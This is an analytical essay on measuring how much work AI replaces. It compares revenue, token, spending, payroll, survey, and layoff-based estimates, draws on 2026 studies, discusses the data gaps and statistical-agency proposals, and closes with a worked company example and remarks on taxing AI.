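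Gross revenue is the better choice for estimating replaced labor, because the customer compares the full price with the cost of a person. But adding up the gross revenue of several companies can count the same money twice. If a law firm pays a software company $100 for a tool that checks contracts, and the software company pays OpenAI $40 of that for tokens, the two sellers report $140 of revenue between them. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) removed this double counting and estimated worldwide revenue from AI software and services at about $72 billion in 2025. It left out another $180 billion of AI chip sales, because AI companies and cloud providers buy the chips to produce the services.

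"Annualized" revenue usually extends sales from a short period, such as a month, over twelve months, so it is not the amount a company received in a year. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products.

For a fast-growing company, annualized revenue can be much higher than revenue for the calendar year. According to figures in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second, so second-quarter revenue was about $6.7 billion. If the first quarter was no better than the second and the fourth brings in $12.5 billion, a quarter of the annualized $50 billion, OpenAI's revenue for the year will be at most about $36 billion.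 An estimate of how much work AI was doing in late November should use the annualized $50 billion, while an estimate for all of 2026 should use the $36 billion.

### Why the count can shrink as replacement grows

The ten clerks from the first section handed AI 600 emails a week, which had been three full-time jobs' worth of work. If each clerk costs the firm $1,000 a week and the AI company charges $1 per email, the AI company earns $600 a week, which a revenue-based estimate converts to 0.6 workers. A year later, the price has fallen to 25 cents and the firm gives the AI 1,200 emails a week. The AI now does six people's work, but revenue has dropped to $300 a week, so the estimate falls to 0.3 workers.

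The replaced work doubled, but the estimate halved because the relative price fell from 20% to 5%. Anyone who keeps using the old relative price will conclude that AI is replacing less work than before.

The average price US businesses paid per million tokens fell about 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, according to data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, reported in Fortune (2026).

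Total spending can still rise if use grows faster than prices fall. Fortune (2026) also reports a finding by the consulting firm Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew by 450%. Customers therefore bought 5.5 times as many tokens and spent about 2.75 times as much, so revenue understated the growth in tokens by half. It may have understated the growth in finished work by less, because Bain also found that agents use more tokens per request as they take on harder tasks.

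### Work that disappears from the statistics

SemiAnalysis uses "dark output" for work done by AI that economic statistics miss or badly distort. One of its examples is a basic will, which a lawyer might write for $150 and AI can write for about 50 cents. If the person uses AI, they still get a will, but the statistics show 50 cents of revenue for an AI company instead of $150 for a lawyer.

Statistical agencies estimate how much legal work was done by dividing law firms' total revenue by an index of legal prices, not by counting jobs such as wills. Suppose a town's lawyers write 100 simple wills at $150 each and handle 10 complicated estates at $3,000 each, for a total of $45,000. AI then takes over all the simple wills at $50 each. The lawyers now earn $30,000, a third less, and their average price per job rises from $409 to $3,000. Statistics that don't adjust for the change in the mix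 of jobs will show less legal work at higher prices, although the town still gets the same 110 jobs done.

AI revenue also misses nearly all of this replacement. The AI company earned $50 for work that used to bring in $15,000, a relative price of about 0.3%. At an annual wage of $100,000, its revenue equals the cost of 0.0005 workers, while the fees the lawyers lost equal the cost of 0.15 workers.

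SemiAnalysis also describes a firm that stops buying a $10,000 human resources service and does the work itself with $10 of tokens, and says that GDP falls by $9,990. This is true of a household that stops paying a lawyer, because household spending counts directly toward GDP, but it is doubtful for a firm. GDP counts only final products, so if the firm keeps selling the same goods at the same prices, its profit rises by the $9,990 that the supplier lost and GDP stays the same. The human resources industry does shrink in the statistics, which could mislead anyone looking for the effects of AI industry by industry.

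If an AI supplier has enough market power to keep charging $10,000 for the service, revenue still reflects both the output and the replaced labor. The relative price is 100%, so dividing revenue by wages gives the right answer. Revenue works best as a measure of replaced labor where AI has not lowered the price of the work.

### Revenue that replaces nobody

A lot of AI revenue has little to do with anyone's paid work. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users, and advertising brings in about 6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, according to 虎嗅网. If those users paid an average of $15 a month, subscriptions would bring in $18 billion a year, more than a third of the $50 billion. Part of that pays for private use.

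But subtracting all consumer revenue would be wrong. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write a will may have saved a lawyer's fee, and some employees use a personal subscription at work. Advertising revenue is easier to exclude, since advertisers are paying for people's attention.

New activity is harder to separate from replaced labor because both produce the same kind of revenue. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a literature review that used to cost $2,000 and now costs $2. A firm that once paid for one review a year might now run one before each of 500 projects. It would spend $1,000 on AI but replace only $2,000 of paid work, because it would not have bought the other 499 reviews at the old price. Valuing all 500 at that price would give $1 million of replaced labor, 500 times too much. SemiAnalysis sees anecdotal signs that a large fraction of token spending is for new work, but nobody outside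 the AI companies can see what the tokens were for.

Another problem is that some customers may be buying AI only because investors are paying for part of it. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, so it would have needed about 2.35 times as much revenue to cover its costs. If it raised its prices that much, AI that costs a tenth of a worker's pay would still cost less than a quarter of it, and most firms would keep using it. But a $150 attempt at the $600 freelance project would cost about $350, and at a 41.3% success rate the client would do better to hire the freelancer. The loss probably overstates the subsidy to users, because OpenAI also spends heavily on developing new models.

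A payment for AI shows that the buyer expected it to be worth at least its price. This is stronger evidence of the AI's value than an exposure score or a benchmark result, because the buyer had money at stake. The buyer could be wrong, particularly in the first months of a trial, so a renewed contract is better evidence than a new one.

### AI spending compared with payroll

Some researchers compare what firms spend on AI with what they pay their staff. This avoids the question of how AI companies record their sales and shows where the spending takes place.

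AI spending varies widely among firms. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that the top 1% of firms by AI spending spend $7,450 per employee per month, the top 10% spend $611 and the median firm spends $11.38. TechInformed gives nearly the same figures from Ramp's summer 2026 report, which covers more than 70,000 businesses. It lists $7,401 for the top 1% and $12 for the median firm, or about $89,000 and $144 per employee per year.

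If an employee costs $200,000 a year, the firms at the top spend about 44% as much on AI as on staff. Ramp describes even their spending as a fraction of payroll. At the median firm, AI spending is about 0.14% of staff costs if an employee costs $100,000 a year. Ramp's figures include rented computing infrastructure as well as subscriptions and tokens, so a startup that builds AI products can rank near the top without replacing any of its own staff.

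An average across all firms hides how concentrated AI spending is. A survey reported by the Atlanta Fed (2026) implies that private US firms expected to invest about $280 billion in AI in 2026. At $100,000 per worker, that would equal 2.8 million workers. But more than half of the firms expected to spend $200 or less per employee, and a small group with very large budgets accounts for much of the total. Similarly, Ramp's data in Fortune show that the top 1% of spenders provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, so a few customers' decisions can substantially change an estimate based on revenue.

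Like robot density, the ratio of AI spending to payroll can rise because AI spending rises or because payroll falls. A firm with a $10 million payroll that spends $500,000 on AI has a ratio of 5%. If it lays off a fifth of its staff, cutting payroll to $8 million, and raises AI spending to $700,000, the ratio becomes 8.75%. If it keeps everyone and raises AI spending to $875,000, the ratio is also 8.75%. Researchers need both numbers to tell these cases apart.

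In *Closing the Token Gap*, Stocker compares the wage bills of 13 white-collar sectors, taken from official US statistics, with each sector's share of Claude use in Anthropic's records from November 2025. Software engineering's share of use was far larger than its share of wages. Stocker expects other sectors to catch up, with token costs rising and wage bills falling.

Stocker acknowledges that the data are not good enough to measure this. Anthropic could not assign 36% of the use to a sector, and the records mix consumers with businesses and count requests rather than dollars. A large coding task uses many more tokens than an ordinary question, so software's true share of spending is probably even higher. Stocker says simple data would help, namely how much each company spends on AI licenses and tokens, alongside its revenue and labor costs.

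Even with perfect data, I would not expect the shares to converge. Two sectors with the same wage bill will spend the same amount on AI only if AI can do the same fraction of their work at the same price relative to wages. A sector where AI does all the work at 1% of the wage would spend less than one where AI does a tenth of the work at 20% of the wage.

### Paying for each resolved case

Some AI sellers have stopped charging by the user or the token. Bontadini and colleagues note that companies now sell agents per conversation, task or outcome, and that Salesforce charges a fixed rate for each conversation its Agentforce product completes. Researchers can count these units and compare them with human work.

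Suppose a company charges $1 for each customer service case its AI resolves, and earns $10 million a year from 10 million cases. If a clerk needs 12 minutes per case, the same work would take 2 million hours, or 1,000 full-time workers at 2,000 hours a year. If each clerk costs $50,000 a year, dividing the revenue by that cost would give only 200 workers.

The ratio of 200 to 1,000 is the AI's price relative to the clerk's, which can now be measured. Twelve minutes of a clerk's time costs $5, and the AI costs $1, or 20% as much. If the AI's price per case later falls to 50 cents, the number of cases will still show how much work it does.

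The estimate depends heavily on what counts as resolved. A seller might count a case as resolved when the customer stops replying, although some of those customers gave up or phoned a clerk. If a third of the cases come back to a person, the AI replaced the work of at most about 667 clerks. A price per completed conversation is also a weak measure because a conversation can end without solving the customer's problem.

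### AI's share of income

Economists can look for replacement in the national accounts without counting workers. Bontadini and colleagues treat AI as a kind of capital made up of software, data and computing power. They propose tracking the share of income that goes to the owners of AI capital, compared with the share that goes to labor, and the rental price of AI capital, which is what a firm pays to use a given amount of AI for a given time.

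The two are connected by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how strongly firms switch from labor to AI when AI gets cheaper. In the simplest version of their model:

AI's income ÷ labor's income = constant × (wage ÷ rental price of AI)^(σ − 1)

Suppose a firm spends $5 on AI for every $95 on labor, and the price of AI halves while wages stay the same. If the elasticity of substitution σ is 2, the firm uses four times as much AI per hour of labor, and AI's share of spending rises from 5% to about 9.5%. If σ is 0.5, the firm uses only about 1.4 times as much, and AI's share falls to about 3.6%. The firm uses more AI relative to labor in both cases, so a fall in AI's share of spending does not show that replacement has stopped.

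Bontadini and colleagues estimated σ from data on nine industries in 12 countries between 1998 and 2019. Their estimates were below 1 for each way they grouped the inputs: 0.39 for software against everything else, and 0.54 for all capital against labor. If AI behaves like older software, its share of income would shrink as it gets cheaper. That assumption is doubtful, because the data end before ChatGPT, and older software could not write a legal document or answer a customer.

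The income shares are also hard to observe, because most firms rent AI over the internet instead of owning it. If an insurer bought its own AI system, the national accounts would record the income from it as capital income in insurance. If the insurer instead pays an AI company $5 million for the same service, the accounts treat the payment like a purchase of paper or electricity. The capital income then appears in the software industry, and a researcher looking for it in insurance would find almost none.

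Using US data up to 2024, Bontadini and colleagues found that the share of income going to software capital had risen sharply since 2017, mostly within the industry that produces software. It rose only modestly in other industries. When they added firms' payments for cloud services to capital income, the rise outside the software industry became appreciably larger, but those payments also cover data storage and computing unrelated to AI.

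### Adjusting the trend for prices

Firms mostly rent AI, so token prices can stand in for the rental price. Bontadini and colleagues collected the prices of 21 leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026, averaging the prices of input and output tokens. They estimated that prices fell by 24.5% a year, but with so few models the confidence interval runs from a 46% fall to a 6% rise.

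A token from a newer model can also do more, so they divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The adjusted price fell by 38.5% a year, with an interval from 14% to 56%. This adjustment is crude. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores about 130, so a GPT-5 token counts as worth only 15% more, even though GPT-5 can finish tasks that the older model could not do at any price.

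Dividing growth in revenue by the change in price gives the growth in the amount of AI work sold. If revenue triples in a year while adjusted prices fall by 38.5%, customers bought about 4.9 times as much AI work (3 ÷ 0.615). With the unadjusted fall of 24.5%, they bought about four times as much. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about 92% a year, which would mean they bought about 38 times as much. That figure is too high if customers keep moving to newer, more expensive models, as Bain found companies do.

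These trends describe replaced labor only if the replacement share stays constant. If AI companies sell more and more advertising, or customers use cheaper tokens mainly for work that nobody did before, replaced labor grows more slowly than the total.

The price of a specific finished job would be a better measure than the price of a token. If the price of having AI settle a routine refund falls from 80 cents to 40 cents while revenue from settling refunds doubles, AI is settling four times as many, regardless of which model it uses or how many tokens.

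## Employment records, surveys and the data still missing

Employment records need no conversion rate, because they already count people, hours and pay. However, a payroll file may show that a company has fewer clerks than last year without showing why. To find out whether AI is the reason, researchers compare workers or firms that differ in how much AI affects them.

### Young workers on American payrolls

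The most detailed payroll study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated in August 2026. Their data come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by 2023 exposure scores and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

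Employment across the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. There would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest, so the shortfall is 21 ÷ 110, or 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

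The 16% fall in the 2025 version of the study comes from a different measure, which adjusts for what was happening at each firm, so the two numbers don't form a trend. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with the simpler measure because it requires no modeling choices.

Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would equal at most 1.2% of the sample's 2022 employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022, and the shortfall in those groups was 21 jobs per 100 (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21).

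Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, but young workers in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often. The fall in young workers' employment is also largest where people use Claude to automate tasks. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues put automating use, assisting use and total use into one calculation, only automating use predicted a significant fall, of about 10% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations). There is no obvious reason why rising interest rates would affect automated tasks more than assisted ones.

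These records can also be used to test the other units. METR's 50% time horizon grew about 180-fold, from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Over a similar period, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 4%. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the shortfall among young workers widened from 15% to 19%. So far, neither time horizons nor agent capacity has helped predict how many people have jobs. Exposure scores have done better, but only for one age group.

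### Interest rates, over-hiring and degrees

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make firms cautious about hiring, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. According to Brookings, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings in AI-exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT. They argue that interest rates fit the timing better than AI does.

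Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested such explanations by adjusting for them one at a time. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms that have appeared in ADP's records since 2018.

| Adjustment | Growth in most exposed jobs minus growth in least exposed jobs, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
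| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the result, but the adjustment may be too weak. It uses each occupation's response to rate changes before 2020. Those changes mainly affected the production of goods, so the adjustment could miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also changes little, which is evidence against over-hiring in technology as the main cause.

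Adjusting for college degrees halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, and it is unclear which estimate is better. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so the comparison includes few low-exposure jobs that require a degree. If a degree mostly indicates that a job relies on the kind of book knowledge AI reproduces well, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. If something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 points is better.

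The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. This is a fair objection to blaming AI for the whole slowdown, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that jobs least exposed to AI also grew, and the most exposed shrank, in occupations with few graduates.

A fall caused by over-hiring should stop once employment returns to normal. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. This relative employment was back to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, then fell about 17 points further and kept falling after interest rates had peaked.

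Government records show a similar drop. In *You're (not) Hired*, a 2026 Census Bureau paper, Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state by AI exposure, using data that employers must report. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker estimates that interest rate policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025, but not the rapid drop in hiring.

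The gap in ADP's data may be larger than the gap in the whole country. In ADP's data, young workers' employment grew 13.2 percentage points less from 2022 to 2024 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was 2.2 points. The two sources agree closely for professional services, information and finance. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Young people may have found work at employers outside ADP's sample, which contains few very small firms.

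### What the unemployment rate can detect

Massenkoff and McCrory looked for AI's effects in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% who have none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

According to Anthropic, where both researchers work, this method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. Unemployment among the exposed workers was about 3%, so a white-collar recession that doubled it to 6% would be visible, but a slower loss of jobs might not be. A quarter of the US workforce is roughly 40 million people, so a rise of just under 1 point would add almost 400,000 unemployed people without showing up clearly.

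Young people can also fail to find work in an exposed occupation without counting as unemployed in it, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job and a new graduate may not have had one. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore measured how many 22-to-25-year-olds started a new job each month. This age group's rate of entry into exposed occupations was 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, while the rate for older workers did not fall.

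That result is only just statistically significant, partly because monthly job starts are rare. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 2% a month from one 14% lower takes about 40,000 monthly observations in each group. The researchers also acknowledge that young people who don't start an exposed job may have stayed in their old one, taken a different one or gone back to school.

### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

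Exposure studies lack data on whether a worker's employer uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected this data in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

A Danish study compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after November 2022. By December 2024 the difference in earnings and recorded hours was close to zero, even for people who used chatbots every day, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Employment of young workers had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark as well, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

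Interest rates are less of a problem for this design, because comparing one accountant with another cancels out a rate increase that affects all accountants equally. But it also cancels out any effect of AI that is the same for all of them. A firm without chatbots might stop hiring juniors because a rival that uses AI has taken its customers, or because it expects to automate soon. The comparison would miss both effects. The groups also overlap, since about 41% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still used one at work. The records end before coding agents became common in 2025 and 2026.

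Data from the United States are newer but have a similar problem. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked the AI spending of 21,559 firms to workforce records. The firms that spent the most increased their headcount by about 10% after adopting AI, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Headcount did not change significantly at firms that spent little.

Even the high spenders paid an average of only $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. That is about $400 per employee a year, enough for a few subscriptions but far too little to run much of a company's work. Firms that expect to grow may also buy more AI. And the adopters may have grown by taking business from competitors, as the French manufacturers that bought robots did.

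### When the job ads change

Firms can also keep a job and change what it involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used language models to rate 9.4 million US job ads, sampled from more than 188 million posted from January 2021 to June 2025. The models listed the tasks in each ad, then judged whether current AI could substantially cut the time each task takes. Each ad therefore gets its own exposure score, whereas the usual method gives every job in an occupation the same score.

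The average score rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. It can fall because firms advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertise. Suppose half of a firm's ads are for bookkeepers, with a score of 0.8, and half are for site managers, with a score of 0.2. The average is 0.5. A year later, 40% are for bookkeepers, whose score is now 0.7, and the average is 0.4. The shift toward site managers alone would have lowered the average by 0.06, and the lower bookkeeping score alone would have lowered it by 0.05. Together they lower it by 0.10 rather than 0.11, because the lower score applies to a smaller share of the ads.

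Wang and colleagues found that from the third quarter of 2023, changes in which jobs firms advertised explained 52% of the fall in exposure, and changes to the tasks within jobs explained 39%. Senior jobs had higher exposure than junior ones on average. Their exposure fell earlier, and 71% of the change came from firms advertising different jobs. For junior jobs, firms changed both the mix of jobs and the tasks within them.

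This breakdown doesn't identify the cause. US interest rates peaked in mid-2023, which could explain why firms advertised fewer exposed jobs, but is a less convincing explanation for why they rewrote the tasks in jobs they still wanted to fill. Whatever the cause, the 2023 exposure scores used in most employment studies don't measure this rewriting.

### What workers and firms report

Researchers can use surveys to ask workers directly whether AI replaced someone's work. In Epoch AI's July 2026 survey, 20% of workers said AI had taken over a task from a coworker or contractor, counting only tasks that AI handled entirely or almost entirely. The most common such task was analyzing data (7.1% of workers), followed by reading work documents (5.7%) and maintaining records (5.3%).

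But the question set no minimum size for the task, so a five-minute lookup counted as much as a month-long contract. Epoch AI also found that workers saved time on only 53% of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work, and about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. The 20% therefore can't be converted into hours.

Firms report much less replacement. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, of which 10% to 15% respond. According to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a June 2026 report from the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organization, more than 95% of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Among firms that use AI, 44% said they use it to help workers, 10% said they use it to take over tasks, and 11% said it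 had created new tasks.

About 18% of firms used AI in February 2026, and about a tenth of those, or roughly 1.8% of all firms, used it to take over workers' tasks. Of that tenth, 71% said it took over only a small number of tasks, so about 0.5% of all firms used it to take over more. These shares are hard to compare with Epoch AI's 20%, because a firm with five employees counts as much as one with 50,000, and a manager may not know that an analyst now asks a chatbot for help that a colleague used to give.

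Changing the wording of a survey question can shift the measured rate of AI use more than a year of actual change does. The Census Bureau originally asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the reported share of firms using AI rose from 10% to 17%. Goldschlag found estimates for 2025 that ranged from 9% to 78%. The highest came from a survey of executives that also counted technologies such as robotics and autonomous vehicles.

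In the Atlanta Fed's research, executives reported that AI had had little effect on employment so far, but they expected it to lower headcount by 1.2% on average over the next three years. That is 12 jobs at a company with 1,000 employees.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes a monthly count of announced US job cuts by the reason employers give, including AI. Such counts are easy to understand, but their accuracy depends on what companies choose to say. Snap, Cisco and Block all cited AI when they announced layoffs, according to HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, used AI as a rationale for laying off 40% of its staff.

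Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Brookings notes that a CEO can more proudly blame AI for layoffs than admit hiring too many people after the pandemic. Investors also keep asking companies how AI will cut costs. A company that sells AI can present its own layoffs as proof that the product works.

Firms also have reasons not to name AI as a cause of layoffs, since doing so may anger staff and bring bad publicity and attention from politicians. Some may not know whether AI was the cause. If a company redesigns its support department around a chatbot, moves part of the work abroad and loses a big client in the same year, no single reason explains the layoffs.

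Even if companies reported AI layoffs honestly, the count would miss most of the decline in young workers' jobs that payroll data suggest, because that decline has come through reduced hiring rather than layoffs. A better way to check a company's claim that AI replaced its staff is to look at whether its use of AI rose before the layoffs, whether output held up afterward, and whether it rehired for the same work within a year or two.

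### Data that would settle the disagreements

The largest disagreement is between studies that compare occupations and studies that compare firms. The first find that young workers in exposed occupations have fared worse, while the second find no loss at firms that use AI. Linking AI companies' usage logs to payroll records would do much to settle it. Researchers could find the month a firm began using AI to answer customers, then check whether it stopped hiring customer service staff. If hiring slowed just as much at similar firms that did not use AI, the firm's own use of AI would not be the cause.

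Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft hold the logs of AI use, while payroll companies and state unemployment insurance offices hold the employment records. ADP removes firms' identities from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match them to records of AI use. They could only compare states, and found that employment of the young workers most exposed to AI fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. AI companies also have to protect their customers' privacy and have little commercial reason to help show that their products eliminate jobs. Goldschlag suggests that statistical agencies match the two kinds of records under their own confidentiality rules, as they already do with patent records.

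Exposure scores assume that AI at least halves the time a task takes, and AI models' estimates of how long the same work would take a person can differ by a factor of 2.5. Time diaries would show how many hours AI saves. Workers would record the minutes they spend on each task for a few weeks before they get AI and again afterward, including the time spent checking its work. Diaries would also show how workers use the saved time. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent it on other tasks, which may be why their paid hours did not change.

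Hardly anyone has such diaries. Law firms and consultancies that bill by the hour have timesheets, but these are confidential and rarely divide the work finely enough to match a list of tasks. The more urgent problem is that the chance to collect a baseline is disappearing, since nobody can time how a team worked without AI once it uses AI every day.

Firms' invoices would show how much AI spending replaces other spending and at what price, the two unknown conversion rates in estimates based on revenue. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses invoices and card payments from Ramp. According to Goldschlag's summary, firms that had relied more on online freelance marketplaces cut their spending there as they spent more on AI. Freelance work is the easiest to measure because each job has its own price. For employees, researchers would also need payroll records.

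Ramp and other payment and accounting companies hold these data, but their customers are not typical. In February 2026, 48% of the firms in Ramp's index paid for AI, while the Census Bureau estimated that 18% of all firms used it. Invoices for ordinary software can also include AI without listing it separately. The Census Bureau planned to ask about AI expenses in its Annual Integrated Economic Survey for 2025, but by mid-2026 it had published results only for 2023.

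None of these records can fully separate the effects of AI from coincidence, because firms choose when to adopt it. Random or staggered access to AI can separate them. For example, a company with 200 call centers could give AI to 100 chosen by lot, give it to the rest a year later, and compare hiring and paid hours during that year. The comparison would show whether adopters grow because of AI or would have grown anyway.

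Employers and AI vendors control access to AI, so they would have to agree to any trial that randomly assigns it. Dillon and colleagues, cited by Humlum and Vestergaard, have already studied a randomized offer of Microsoft's Copilot and found that take-up depended heavily on the worker's firm. A company convinced that AI works may not want to withhold it from half its offices, and workers in those offices may use their own chatbots. Even a perfect trial inside one company would not measure jobs lost at its competitors.

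### Proposals and reporting rules

Goldschlag makes eleven proposals for US statistical agencies. The most valuable for these disputes is to add occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, the government data that Tucker used. These data come from millions of unemployment insurance records and appear about three quarters late, but they include only a worker's industry, not their occupation. If occupations were added, researchers could repeat the ADP study on a far more complete sample. The Census Bureau could get occupations from tax returns or from employers' reports to the states. Washington State already requires employers to report occupation codes.

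Another proposal would link firms' survey answers about AI use to the records of their employees, which would create an American version of the Danish study. Goldschlag also wants agencies to:

- ask firms about AI every year, and add AI questions to the household survey behind the unemployment rate;
- ask employers how many people they hired or let go because of AI, in the monthly survey of job openings and layoffs;
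- sign data-sharing agreements with AI companies and standardize the usage statistics they publish;
- track new AI businesses and the careers of recent graduates;
- use the national directory of new hires, to which employers must report within 20 days;
- support researchers who work with confidential records.

Goldschlag mentions two bills in Congress that would combine the government's measurement of AI in an AI Workforce Research Hub, which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also calls for. In 2026, senators from both parties wrote to the heads of statistical agencies, asking them to collect data on how many hires, job postings and layoffs result directly from a business's use of AI.

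Other efforts seek data from employers. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. In 2025, New York State added a question about automation to the notices that employers must file before mass layoffs.

Rules like these would produce a more complete count of layoffs blamed on AI, but companies would still decide what to blame. Goldschlag expects firms' own assessments to become less reliable the longer they use AI, because it gets harder to separate AI's effects from those of other changes. Requiring firms to report their AI spending and their headcount by occupation would avoid this problem, because a company can check both figures in its own accounts and does not have to give a reason for job cuts.

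### Disputes that are choices

Even with every log, diary and invoice, two economists could disagree about how much weight an exposure score should give to software that nobody has built. One may want to know what AI can do today, and the other what a worker starting a 40-year career should prepare for.

Anyone measuring how much work AI replaces also has to choose how good AI's work must be to count as done, and whether to count jobs, hours or wages. Replacing ten hours of a lawyer's work counts the same in hours as replacing ten hours of a clerk's, but not in wages. If a clerk spends five minutes saved by AI on writing a friendlier email, some people will say AI replaced five minutes of work, while others will say it replaced none.

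AI's total effect on U.S. employment is a factual question that data may never fully settle, because researchers cannot observe what employment would have been without AI. More data on firms could narrow the range of plausible answers, but any estimate would still depend on an assumption about employment without AI.

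## What each unit would tell a government about the same company

Suppose a company has 1,000 office staff who each work 1,800 hours a year, or 225 eight-hour days, and earn $60,000. Over a year, AI does work that would have taken them 360,000 hours, a fifth of the total. The staff spend half of the time saved checking the AI's work and serving new customers, so the company needs 100 fewer people. It lays nobody off but does not replace 100 people who leave. It pays $2 million for 2 trillion AI tokens.

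The table shows the company's result in each unit and how that result changes if the price of tokens halves. In the last column, the company also uses twice as many tokens for the same work, for example by having AI read longer files before it answers.

| Unit | Result | Token price halves | Price halves, token use doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot density | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure score | 60%, before and after AI | 60% | 60% |
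| Time horizon of the best AI | About a week | About a week | About a week |
| Success rate on freelance projects | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Workers, from AI spending | 33 | 17 | 33 |
| Workers, from tokens | 1,100 to 37,000 | 1,100 to 37,000 | 2,200 to 74,000 |
| Gross hours replaced, in full-time workers | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Net employment change | −100 | −100 | −100 |

Robot density is zero because the company has no robots. The exposure score rates tasks from a national list, so it was already 60% before the company bought any AI. The score can even fall as AI takes over work. If all 100 people who left had jobs with a score of 90%, the company's average would fall to about 57% for the remaining 900, and it would look less exposed after AI had taken over a fifth of its work. The time horizon and the success rate describe AI models, so they are the same for a company that uses no AI.

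The company pays $2 million for AI to do work that would have cost $12 million in wages. Dividing its AI spending by a salary therefore gives about 33 workers, when the AI does the work of 200.

The token estimates use two rates: 240,000 tokens a day, based on thinking speed, and 8 million, based on METR's tasks. Even the lower estimate is larger than the company's whole staff, mainly because those rates count only output tokens. If only one token in 26 is output, the estimate becomes 43 to 1,400 workers. That range includes the right answer but is too wide to plan with.

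Existing government records would contain only one of these results, the fall from 1,000 staff to 900, and not the reason for it. The 200 is in the table only because the example assumes it.

When the price or use of tokens changes, only the estimates based on spending and tokens change, while the company still has 900 staff. Over time, cheaper tokens would probably lead the company to give AI more work, and only then would the gross hours rise.

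### A tax base does not have to measure replacement

Governments could still tax AI. Many tax fuel to help pay for roads, although liters of fuel are a poor measure of the damage a vehicle does. A tax base mainly has to be easy to measure, hard to hide and likely to grow along with the costs it pays for.

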